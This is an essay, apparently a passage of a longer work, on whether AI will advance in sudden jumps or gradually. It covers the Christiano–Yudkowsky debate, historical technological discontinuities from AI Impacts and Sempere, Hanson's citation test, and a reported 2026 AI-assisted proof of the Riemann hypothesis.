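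Christiano thinks sudden jumps happen mostly in fields where few people work, and become rarer as money and researchers arrive, because the newcomers have already tried the easy improvements. By his account, AlphaGo was a sudden jump because individual programmers had done most of the earlier work on Go before DeepMind, a large laboratory, took it up. He estimated the size of the jump using Elo ratings, which measure how often one player beats another. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo's successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. Programs had previously improved by about 200 points a year, so DeepMind had made 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for faster hardware and a generous testing method, Christiano put the system about ten years ahead of schedule, which he admitted was a lot more than his first estimate of about five.

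Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky then turned to whether AI as a whole could jump like this. Shulman argued that when thousands or millions of people contribute to a field, their separate advances average out into fairly steady progress. He already expected AI to speed up its own development, and he argued that it would take a second piece of luck for a secret algorithm to produce a huge leap at the same moment, with no worse version before it.

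Yudkowsky thinks this assumes that investors know where to look. Christiano is right only if nobody can spend a billion dollars on the path that leads to AGI before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it. But important advances often come from approaches that get little investment, even in a rich industry. In 2015 companies were spending billions on better software, but no other team with as many people and as much computing power as AlphaGo's was building a similar system. This objection has some force for a young field, but it weakens as more companies spend heavily on the same kinds of AI, unless they all copy each other and leave the same alternatives untried.

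### The locomotive without its pistons

A reader who commented on the published debate compared Yudkowsky's idea of AGI to a steam locomotive without its pistons or a critical valve. People can push it at perhaps 1 kilometre per hour, and once they fit the missing part, it accelerates to 100. In this analogy, Christiano asks when the locomotive will be going at 20, and Yudkowsky answers that it will pass 20 on its way to 100. It never stays at 20, because people can't push it that fast and a working engine would keep accelerating. In Christiano's picture, 95% of an AGI can exist, and it has a measurable fraction of the full effect.

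A reply in the same thread defended Christiano, arguing that worse engines come before good ones, and that taking a part out of a finished machine shows what that machine needs but little about the machines that led up to it. Another comment added that Savery's, Newcomen's and Watt's engines each lacked something that later engines had but still worked, slowly and wastefully.

Newcomen engines had been condensing steam in the cylinder itself for more than 50 years when Watt invented the separate condenser in 1765. A Watt engine would stop without its condenser, because the steam would have nowhere to condense, so anyone who learned about engines by removing parts from Watt's would wrongly conclude that steam power was impossible before 1765. Those engines had to condense steam, but they didn't need a separate condenser to do it. An AI may likewise depend completely on a component whose job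 an older AI does in a worse way.

The history of steam doesn't entirely support Christiano, though. Papin's apparatus of 1690 already used the central idea of Newcomen's engine, but it couldn't repeat its stroke by itself, so it was almost useless, like the reader's locomotive without pistons. The gradual improvement began only after 1712, when one machine could work continuously at a mine with cheap coal.

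In another reply in the thread, a commenter imagined what Yudkowsky might say. In this imagined response, the first AGI will probably be feeble compared with later ones, just as the first engines were. But how much it changes the world is a separate question that depends on facts about computer science, as the effect of the first atomic bombs depended on nuclear physics. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed a city even though it was far weaker than the hydrogen bombs of the 1950s.

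This reply is correct, and it limits what we can conclude from the steam engine. First versions are bad only in the sense that they are worse than their successors, and some still have large effects. A bad atomic bomb kills tens of thousands of people, even though a bad pump raises only a little water. We need to know something about AGI itself to judge which of these a bad AGI would resemble.

Christiano accepted the atomic bomb as an example but considered it the outer limit of what is plausible. Building it took years and tens of billions of today's dollars, and the country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. He estimated that it took a few more years and billions more dollars before atomic weapons were clearly better than conventional ones at destruction per dollar. Yudkowsky replied that someone can always find a graph on which a new thing looks normal,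 and that measuring destruction per dollar across a whole industry makes even the atomic bomb look ordinary.

### Whether the first flight has already happened

The same disagreement came up over the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wright Flyer flew and earlier machines didn't. The brothers had built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower. He thinks people in 1902 could not have predicted the flight by studying the industries that used the aeroplane's parts, although anyone could fit it into a tidy history of transport afterwards. He expects AGI to simply happen one day in the same way.

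In Cotra's account of Christiano's view, the Wright Flyer supports the other side. The first flight was sudden, but the aircraft was poor, and it took decades of investment before air travel mattered to the economy. Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about which events in AI correspond to which events in aviation. Yudkowsky compares AGI to the first flight, and all AI so far to the carriages and gliders that came before it. Christiano thinks AI has already had its first flight, with something like AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and has since been going through the equivalent of the decades after 1903.

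They were also measuring different things. Cotra explained that Christiano expects steady progress only in measures that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. Hardly anyone was competing over the height flown in a powered aeroplane, so a jump from zero isn't evidence against his view. Whether machines could fly changed suddenly in 1903, years before there was any effect on passenger fares.

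Both descriptions of the Wright Flyer are accurate, so the example doesn't favour either one. The comparison also leaves out what worries Yudkowsky most about AGI, which is that even a poor one might do much of the work of designing a better one, whereas a poor aeroplane helps its makers only by showing them its faults. If a poor AGI can do that work, AGI could affect the economy much sooner after its first version than aircraft did, even if Christiano is right that the first version will be bad.

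### Three formulas for a system of five parts

Suppose a system has five parts, and the quality of each part, *q*, runs from 0 (missing) to 1 (perfect). The system's performance, *P*, could depend on these qualities in three simple ways.

In an additive system, each part contributes separately:

*P* = (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ + *q*₄ + *q*₅) / 5.

In an all-or-nothing system, *P* is 1 if every part is perfect and 0 otherwise. (A more realistic version would set a minimum quality for each part.) In a multiplicative system, the parts multiply one another:

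*P* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × *q*₃ × *q*₄ × *q*₅.

| Condition of the parts | Additive | All-or-nothing | Multiplicative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One missing, four perfect | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| One at 0.1, four perfect | 0.82 | 0 | 0.1 |
| All five at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.33 |

A multiplicative system produces much of what both sides describe, depending on how its parts improve. Neither side therefore needs an extreme formula, although Christiano's description of an AI with 95% of the parts having a measurable share of the effect sounds additive, and the example of a locomotive without pistons is all-or-nothing.

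If all five parts are mediocre and each improves by 10% a year, performance rises by 61% a year, because 1.1 to the fifth power is 1.61. This growth is fast but smooth, as Christiano expects. If four parts are perfect and the fifth is stuck at 0.1, fixing the fifth multiplies performance by ten at once, as Yudkowsky expects. In the additive system, the same fix would raise performance by only 22%.

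How sudden the progress looks also depends on the scale of the graph. Suppose all five parts start at 0.1 and engineers perfect them one at a time. Performance rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and then 1. Each repair multiplies performance by ten, so a logarithmic scale shows five equal steps. On an ordinary scale, the line stays near zero until the last repair, which adds 90% of the final performance. People would probably call the last repair the breakthrough, although it was no bigger than the other four and would have achieved almost nothing if it had come first.

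Engineers can tell the formulas apart by damaging a working system. If they cut one part to half its quality, performance falls to 0.9 in the additive system, 0.5 in the multiplicative one and 0 in the all-or-nothing one. If they then halve a second part, performance falls to 0.8 in the additive system and 0.25 in the multiplicative one. But the test applies only to the design they damage, and an earlier design may have worked without the part, as steam engines did before Watt's condenser.

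A historian can instead check whether the same improvement was worth more once other parts were better, which an additive formula can't account for. The Cornish engines are a fairly clear case. Woolf's second cylinder gained him little at the pressures of 1825, but it became standard in steamships once boilers could hold higher pressures.

Christiano and colleagues mentioned that one sign in favour of Yudkowsky's view would be AI that looks very smart but adds little value until it has the whole picture. As of late 2026, however, incomplete systems are quite useful. OpenAI's agents, for example, do a good deal of the company's research work, although they seldom do high-level planning. So AI in general is not all-or-nothing. But people currently do the jobs that the AI does badly, and an outside observer can't see how much it would achieve if they didn't. AI could therefore still be multiplicative,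 and AI that improves itself with no human help could still have a threshold.

No one has a list of the parts AGI needs. In 2021, Yudkowsky thought it needed at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four. Christiano didn't think that GPT-3, then the leading language model, lacked any "core of generality". He expected its successors to improve smoothly to human level with more layers and fairly small changes. Engineers can't test what happens when they damage a part that nobody has identified, so we can only test this side of the dispute by waiting to see how AI develops.

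### The tests they proposed

Christiano was frustrated that Yudkowsky kept saying people like him were surprised by events, and offered to bet on almost anything. He suggested benchmark scores, revenue from coding tools, wages and the size of industries. Yudkowsky thought they would fail to find a bet, because both would predict the next few years by extending existing trends or copying good forecasters. He preferred to bet on many trends at once, and expected more of them to break upwards than Christiano's view allowed, but they never agreed on terms.

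One of Yudkowsky's examples of surprise is also doubtful. He remembered skilled forecasters giving AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee Sedol, but a reader found that two forecasting sites had given it about 65% just before the match. AlphaGo's win against the European champion some months earlier had already surprised people and changed their minds.

Christiano and colleagues made more progress on the size of individual ideas, which they discussed in terms of how much more computing the old method would need to match the new one. Christiano said he would be surprised if a single idea helped more than spending four times as much on computing, and that even smaller jumps would surprise him as the field grew. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer. Christiano looked up the original paper and read its results as a gain of about 100-fold for translating English into German and about 10-fold for English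 into French. He admitted that this surprised him and counted against his view. But he still forecast that gains that large would not continue, and said that teams of 10 or 20 people getting 100-fold gains as AI approached transformative levels would be very far from the world he expected. Yudkowsky expected more gains as large as the transformer's.

This is a good test because it addresses the disputed point, whether a missing idea can hold back a heavily funded field, but it is hard to carry out. Christiano wanted a comparison with the best competing system at the same date, on a task that many people were already trying to improve. Yudkowsky doubted that companies would publish such data for expensive models. He also suspected that old methods stop improving beyond a certain size. If so, no amount of extra computing would let them match the new idea, and there would be no multiple to measure.

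Yudkowsky also used spending as a test. He said that if people spent more than $50 billion on a single AGI project, that would slightly favor Christiano's view. Spending $10 trillion would favor it much more, and he guessed that this was perhaps 20 times as likely under Christiano's view as under his own. He noted that low spending would not be equally strong evidence for his own view, because Christiano had not said when the high spending would happen.

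Yudkowsky therefore suggested an event that was possible on his view but would be odd on Christiano's: an automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed this hypothesis about where a certain function equals zero in 1859, and it would help to explain how the prime numbers are distributed. Proving it would require great intellectual ability but would make hardly any money. Christiano expects powerful AI to affect the economy as it develops, whereas Yudkowsky thinks a machine could prove a famous theorem when AI has barely affected the economy.

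Christiano gave a one-third chance that an automated proof would come before world output grew at a sustained 7% a year, a rate that doubles output in about ten years, compared with about 20 years at 3.5%. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90%. Yudkowsky said he was mainly sure that the growth would not come first. He gave the proof a 40% chance of arriving before AI ended the world if the end came within about five years, and 65% if it took relatively long. He asked whether Christiano would at least agree that a proof before rapid growth sounded more like the world Yudkowsky expected than the one Christiano expected.

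The next day Christiano more or less declined. He said the proof was "not that surprising", since formal mathematics seemed to be somewhere in the middle of the range of useful things AI could do, and researchers already had an obvious approach that was working reasonably well. Growth of 7% would come fairly late in his scenario, leaving plenty of time for a proof first.

### The proof of November 2026

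On 20 November 2026, just over five years later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check each step of an argument. Two independent groups confirmed the next day that it was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

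Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had defined an automated proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, directing the search towards particular approaches while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. Near the end Claude was far ahead of him, and he does not yet understand every argument in the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that Claude's advances went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. It seems fair to count the proof as automated because Claude did a large share of the difficult work, though a strict judge could refuse because a person chose the direction.

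By Christiano's figures, world output was growing by 3 to 4% a year when he and Yudkowsky spoke. It has not reached a sustained 7% since, so the proof came first. Yudkowsky had thought that order would fit his view better.

This should change people's minds only a little. Christiano gave that order a one-third chance. Yudkowsky's 40 to 65% can be treated as roughly his chance for the same thing, because he didn't expect the growth to come first. The result was then between 1.2 and 2 times as likely on his view as on Christiano's. Someone who began with equal confidence in both views would move to between 55% and 66% confidence in Yudkowsky's. If we instead used the 90% that Christiano had guessed for him, that confidence would still rise to only 73%.

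The speed of the result surprised people more than its order. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and in about 2035 a week before the result. These forecasts of AI's mathematical ability were badly wrong, but that doesn't show that AI lacked one part and then acquired it, because forecasters can be just as wrong about an ability that grows smoothly but quickly.

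A slightly worse result came first. On 6 October, six weeks before the great result, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians regarded as a stepping stone to the full hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, called the first result a colossal shock and the second "several orders of magnitude more shocking". The two results fit Christiano's premise but still gave people almost no time to prepare, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about the premise in 2021.

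Yudkowsky took the proof as a serious warning. He compared it to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade but suggests that enrichment could go further. He thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test of success, including improving AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. In that case, AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

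Yudkowsky himself raised a similar doubt in 2021. He worried that the Riemann hypothesis might be unusually easy to attack with existing methods, even while large gaps remained between those methods and AGI. If he was right, the proof is weak evidence about how many parts are missing, because a system can be superb at mathematics and still lack the part it needs for other tasks.

Economic growth would be a better test, but it could support only Christiano's view in time to be useful. Yudkowsky said that if world output grew by 10% in a year, clearly because AI had spread widely, he would accept that Christiano's forecast was starting to come true. He could not name an equally clear sign for his own view. If AGI arrives as suddenly as he expects, growth will look ordinary until it does, but Christiano would also expect ordinary growth in 2026 if the takeoff is still some years away.

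## How often technologies have advanced in large jumps

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued from a handful of famous inventions, which can show that sudden progress is possible but not how often it happens. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, tried to count. Its researchers collected historical records for 38 measures of technology, such as the height of the tallest building and the price of books, and looked for points far ahead of the earlier trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports what they found. (She gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another.)

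According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts found about 90 candidate cases by asking for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty for good ones, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. For each candidate, it looked for data on a measure that people would naturally care about, such as the cotton a worker could clean in a day. It left out many candidates because it could not find data, and it avoided measures that someone could have constructed just to contain a jump.

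To compare jumps in such different things, they converted each into years of progress at the earlier rate:

*size of jump in years* = (new value − last value) / earlier gain per year − years since the last value.

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is worth 95 years. Where progress had been exponential, the researchers counted proportional gains, such as doublings, instead of units.

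They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that it clearly departed from a well-established trend. If a trend line is drawn through only a few scattered records, a point centuries ahead of it may not be very surprising.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

Ten events produced large, robust jumps. The sizes in the table come mostly from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a project page that the group updated until 2020.

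| Event | Date | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, a steamship | 1858 | Size of largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
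| Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, New York | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
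| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

Several of these jumps had little to do with new ideas. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, apparently because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought a ship that size was worth building. It never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun carried a small load and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, but the German army wanted to frighten Parisians. Someone probably could have built either one earlier but had no good reason to.

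The 1919 flight is more useful for thinking about technologies that need several advances. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But an aeroplane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to cross in one hop, and aircraft took 16 years to reach that range. They got much faster over those years, so the first crossing was at about four times the speed of the best liner, and the gradual improvement showed up in the Atlantic record as a single jump.

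Missiles also had to cross a threshold. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs a very high speed to reach another continent. Grace roughly calculates that the shortest Atlantic crossing required about 7,000 knots, when the record for aircraft was 288. Anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted that the record would jump sharply when a rocket first flew far enough. Smooth progress on one measure can therefore produce a jump on another, and people tracking the first may be able to predict the jump.

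### How the choice of measure decides the result

Nuclear weapons produced the largest jump in the table. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. Early gunpowder scored about 0.5, and the best explosives before 1945 scored about 2. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, counts this as slightly less than two doublings in 1,100 years. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, scored about 4,500. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes just over 11 doublings, which would have taken about 6,100 years at the earlier rate of one doubling every 550 years.

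Grace first estimated the jump at about 6,000 years of progress, and AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* later put it at about 7,000. Both estimates assume that explosives had been improving exponentially. A straight line through the same rounded figures gives more than three million years. The jump is enormous under either assumption, but the number of years means little by itself.

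The jump disappears if we measure explosive power per dollar instead of per kilogram. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Building one more bomb like Fat Man in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if we divide the cost of the whole programme among the nine bombs made by then. This comparison favours TNT, because its price leaves out the casing and everything else in a conventional weapon. Still, there is no sign that nuclear explosions were cheaper at first, which fits Christiano's 2021 argument that atomic weapons took some years to beat conventional ones on destruction per dollar. A general who wanted to destroy a city with one aircraft would have cared more about power per kilogram.

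The 7,000-year figure also doesn't support Yudkowsky's comparison between self-improving AI and a nuclear reactor. Grace points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that the reactor illustrates a different jump, the sudden start of a chain reaction. Explosive power per kilogram jumped because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones.

The *Great Eastern* shows that the size of a jump can depend heavily on the curve used to measure it. The 400-year figure assumes that ships had been growing exponentially. British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who studied the ship separately in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, got about 40 years, but he used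 length instead of tonnage and counted the time until somebody built a longer ship.

Some famous inventions produced no clear jump. AI Impacts expected penicillin's effect to be visible in American deaths from syphilis, since treating syphilis was one of its main early uses. Deaths fell steeply, but the fastest fall began slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use, and neither deaths nor cases moved more than ten years ahead of trend. Doctors already had a syphilis drug that people called the "magic bullet". Penicillin doesn't seem to have been much more effective in patients who took it, but it was far less unpleasant, so more patients probably accepted treatment. AI Impacts looked only at syphilis, and penicillin may have caused a jump in the treatment of other infections.

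Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for removing seeds from cotton, was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the records are too poor to be sure. Two obscure gins from earlier in the century look like much bigger jumps. The project also covered two measures of AI, the strength of chess programs and the error rate in the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won. Neither jumped as much as ten years ahead of its trend, though the image-recognition record covered only two years before AlexNet.

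### How common large jumps are

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. These jumps accounted for an average of 14% of the progress in a trend.

These figures are probably too high for technology in general, since people had suggested most of the cases because they looked like jumps. AI Impacts says this and offers its results only as a loose upper bound. Even in this sample, most progress did not come from large, robust jumps.

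Jumps were also much more common in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, than in other measures. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting moderate and doubtful ones, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. A single rich or determined buyer can order a gigantic ship but would find it much harder to change the number of books a continent produces.

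These results are hard to turn into a forecast, even without the selection problem. On average, a trend had a large, robust jump about once in 1,000 years, which gives a 1% chance per decade. But many of the trends cover centuries in which little happened or from which little evidence survives. Large, robust jumps also made up 1.4% of new data points. If a modern measure sets a new record every year, that rate gives a 13% chance per decade. The 13% figure seems closer to the situation in AI, where new records are frequent, but a field with frequent records may also advance in smaller steps.

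Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't looking for jumps. After reading about each, mostly on Wikipedia, he decided that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the jumps big, so 24% of the technologies on the list had a big jump. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and estimated that about 10% of technologies have a large, robust jump at some point.

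Earlier work by AI Impacts provides a limited check on that guess of a third. AI Impacts had already studied eight of Sempere's 50 technologies and found large, robust jumps in three of them. Eight cases are very few, though, and one of the AI Impacts researchers thought that even 10% might be too high. Some entries on the list, such as robotics, cover dozens of separate technologies, and a field that broad can easily contain one jump even if jumps are rare.

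Sempere's sample is much fairer than AI Impacts', but his evidence is weaker, because he usually had no data series and relied on his own judgement. He also suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. For technologies that did have a big jump, he put the chance of one at about 1% a year, leaving out the years before 1750. He then raised his estimate for AI to a 30% chance of ever having a large, robust jump, but said he had no principled method for the adjustment.

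In the discussion of Sempere's survey, one reader argued that people worried about AI are not concerned with one particular measure, since a jump in persuasion, programming or military planning could matter just as much. If 20 such measures each have an independent 1% chance of a large jump in a decade, the chance of at least one jump is about 18%. A forecaster could therefore think that large jumps are rare on any one measure and still expect a fair chance of a dangerous jump.

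### Four patterns around major advances

While working on these cases, Korzekwa noticed four patterns in how major technologies arrive, and described them in an essay for AI Impacts. He left out achievements such as giant ships, which depended more on someone wanting to build them than on new methods.

Korzekwa's first pattern is that the first version is almost always terrible. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed within weeks. The 1919 flight ended in a crash landing in Ireland. His explanation is that the easiest way to reach a milestone is to sacrifice everything else. For example, a crew crossing an ocean in a converted bomber needs range but not bombs.

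He thinks the clearest exception is the atomic bomb, because the Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly and had very little material to test. Newcomen's engine is a partial exception too. It was very wasteful, but collieries bought it.

Korzekwa's second pattern is fast improvement after the first version. Sailing ships took roughly 300 years to double their average speed across the Atlantic, steamships took about 50, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in less than 40. The maximum intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but about every six months in the 15 years after the first laser in 1960. A new device has many easily fixed faults, which people find once they start using it. Grace noticed something similar in the data on jumps, where 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and 14 of those had at least one such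 change at the same time as a jump.

Korzekwa mentions computer chips as another exception to this pattern, since they have improved at a remarkably steady rate through several changes in the underlying technology. The early steam engine also fits the pattern poorly, because its big gains in fuel efficiency began more than 50 years after Newcomen's first engine.

Third, lesser-known advances often come shortly before the famous one. Before the laser, researchers on the Manhattan Project had made extremely bright flashes by setting off explosives in argon gas. Penicillin followed the "magic bullet", and the telegraph and the aeroplane both first crossed the Atlantic during a century in which steamships cut the crossing time to a quarter. Korzekwa's explanation, which is mundane but may be enough, is that nearly all technology was speeding up between 1700 and 1950, so almost any invention from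 that period would have followed some other recent advance.

The fourth pattern is that experts disagree about what will work until somebody makes it work. The team that laid the first Atlantic cable disagreed about how signals travel through long wires, and that disagreement eventually led to the cable's failure. Some Manhattan Project scientists expected the first bomb not to explode at all. Few of those racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. But Korzekwa thinks these experts mostly knew which questions were open. Researchers studying penicillin argued about whether it was stable and how well it would treat patients, but agreed that the mould made something that stopped bacteria growing.

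Korzekwa did not test the patterns statistically, and most of his examples come from the same collection of suspected jumps. He gives about a 50% chance that at least one pattern is mostly wrong. But if the four patterns were equally reliable and independent of each other, each would still have about an 84% chance of being broadly right. The first seems the most reliable, because there is a good reason to expect it and he found only one clear exception. The third is probably the weakest, since general acceleration could explain it entirely.

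Korzekwa expects that if AI follows these patterns, important new abilities will appear first in rather poor systems and then improve very quickly, while experts are still arguing about whether they are possible. He makes an exception for a project with many billions of dollars in funding, whose first version might already be dangerous, as the first atomic bomb was.

### Hanson's case that progress is rarely lumpy

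In March 2018 Hanson argued that one AI team could pull far ahead of all the others only if AI advanced in unusually large jumps. He thinks research clearly shows that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances, and that this has so far been true of computer science and AI too. He allows for exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

Yudkowsky had recently offered AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of AlphaGo, as evidence of lumpiness. It learned Go without studying human games and became stronger than the versions trained on them. Hanson replied that one large jump, like one big earthquake, should not much change anyone's estimate of how often such events happen. He said two large jumps in a row would be better evidence.

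A reader objected that the first atomic bomb also depended on many small advances. None of them produced an explosion alone, but the finished bomb yielded about 20 kilotons. *Lumpiness*, a page on a personal wiki about AI safety, similarly argues that AI could need many small insights and still be all-or-nothing. Hanson seems to have in mind a case where progress accumulates with each insight.

His evidence on the size of innovations cannot settle whether AGI needs one breakthrough or many. It is more relevant to his other concern, whether one team could get far ahead. If AGI needs hundreds of small advances by different people, the team that makes the last one will have rivals who know most of the others. Its lead could still matter if the last advance is powerful enough and the rivals need months to copy it.

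### Testing the claim with citations

Hanson also proposed a test. Researchers tend to cite important papers more, so a field with lumpier progress should have more unequal citations. But he had read in *Science* that citations follow nearly the same distribution in most fields. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano had found this in *Universality of citation distributions* (2008) by dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A paper with 50 citations in a field that averages 10 scores 5, as does one with 500 in a field that averages 100. Hanson said he would take it as evidence against his view if citations were much more unequal among recent papers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, than among papers in other fields, but he expected they would not be. A few days later he suggested doing the same with the value and citations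 of patents.

Hanson himself raised the objection that a paper's citations might depend on its rank in its field and not on the size of the advance. Suppose the best discovery in one field is a hundred times as valuable as the tenth best, and in another field only twice as valuable. If researchers in both fields give papers of the same rank the same share of citations, the two fields will have the same citation curve. Hanson thought this would be surprising, but it would explain why the curves are so similar. The similarity therefore can't show whether all fields are equally lumpy or citations are just a bad measure of lumpiness.

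Another problem with using citations to show that small advances matter most is that a few papers receive a large share of them. *The skewness of computer science* (Franceschet, 2009) found that, among papers from 1999, the most cited 7% of journal papers received more than half of all citations to journal papers, and the most cited 3% of conference papers received more than half of those to conference papers. If citations measured value accurately, most of the value in computer science would come from a small minority of papers. Hanson's test avoids this problem because it only measures whether machine learning is more unequal than other fields, but a field can be typical and still be quite lumpy.

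The similarity between fields is also only approximate. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011) checked 184 fields in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*. If citations, adjusted for each field's average, followed the same distribution in every field, about 10% of each field's papers should be among the top 10% overall. The share was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Excluding uncited papers reduced this to 23 of 176 fields, compared with 14 expected. The differences were much larger when they counted only three years of citations, which is a problem for any test on recent papers.

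Nobody seems to have run the test exactly as Hanson described it, but several studies come close. They mostly use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and close to 1 if a few papers have nearly all of them.

*Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examined 60,406 papers from seven leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The Gini coefficients for citations were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. At ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, papers had a mean of 230 citations but a median of only 35. That is very unequal, but Franceschet had found coefficients of 0.73 for journal papers and 0.88 for conference papers across computer science, years before the recent AI boom. These studies selected papers differently, so small differences between their coefficients mean little.

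Citations look more unequal in machine learning than in other parts of AI. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, ranked papers by citations and measured how quickly the numbers fell from the top of the list. On their fitted curves, the tenth paper in machine learning would have about 6% as many citations as the first, compared with about 13% in research on web search and information retrieval. (These percentages assume that the exponents printed as 1,200 and 900 mean 1.2 and 0.9.) Inequality generally peaked for papers from 2015 to 2019, the period that includes the transformer. However, machine learning usually had the steepest curve in earlier periods as well, so the recent breakthroughs cannot fully explain its greater inequality.

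Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence against Hanson's expectation in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. The Gini coefficient for citations stayed at about 0.60 until 2017, then rose to a peak of 0.69 before easing slightly. The timing fits the idea that the transformer was an unusually large advance.

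Citation inequality may have risen for other reasons. More than half of the researchers who changed subfields moved into AI, and newcomers to a popular field may all cite the same few papers. AI also grew from 40% of computer-science papers in 2017 to more than 55% in 2025. If AI papers receive more citations on average, this growth can make citations across computer science more unequal even if nothing changes within AI. Lu and colleagues did not compare the rise with trends in other sciences, as Hanson's test requires.

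The patent test is further from an answer. Hanson asked whether a few AI patents hold an unusually large share of the total value. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) reports that AI patents are worth more on average than other patents in both countries, but an average doesn't show how that value is distributed among them.

Some readers doubted that public records could show how often technologies advance in large jumps, because companies may keep their most important advances secret. Hanson answered that the people who called recent progress lumpy were pointing to published results. That was a fair reply to them, but it didn't address the possibility of one company making a breakthrough and not publishing it, which matters most for whether a single team could get far ahead.

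## Whether AI has advanced by a few ideas, many ideas or more computing power

Citations are only an indirect measure of how big each advance in AI was. Several groups have now measured this more directly by training old and new designs side by side. A simpler account is that AI is close to Leonardo's case, in that the main idea was decades old and only needed fast chips and plenty of data.

### An old idea waiting for chips

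Rosenblatt designed his perceptron in the late 1950s, and AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012. AlexNet's makers trained it on two graphics chips made for video games, using about 1.2 million labelled photographs collected from the internet. The chips and the photographs were enabling technologies, like the helicopter's light engine.

Rosenblatt's perceptron would have failed even on a 2012 computer, because it had only one layer of adjustable connections, which limits what a network can learn however long it trains. To train several layers, researchers needed backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's error to find how much each connection contributed to it. This method came into wide use only after 1986. *AI Generations* (2025) argues that algorithms, more than chips or data, held AI back in its early decades, and that the breakthrough in deep learning (the use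 of networks with many layers) depended on the earlier work on algorithms.

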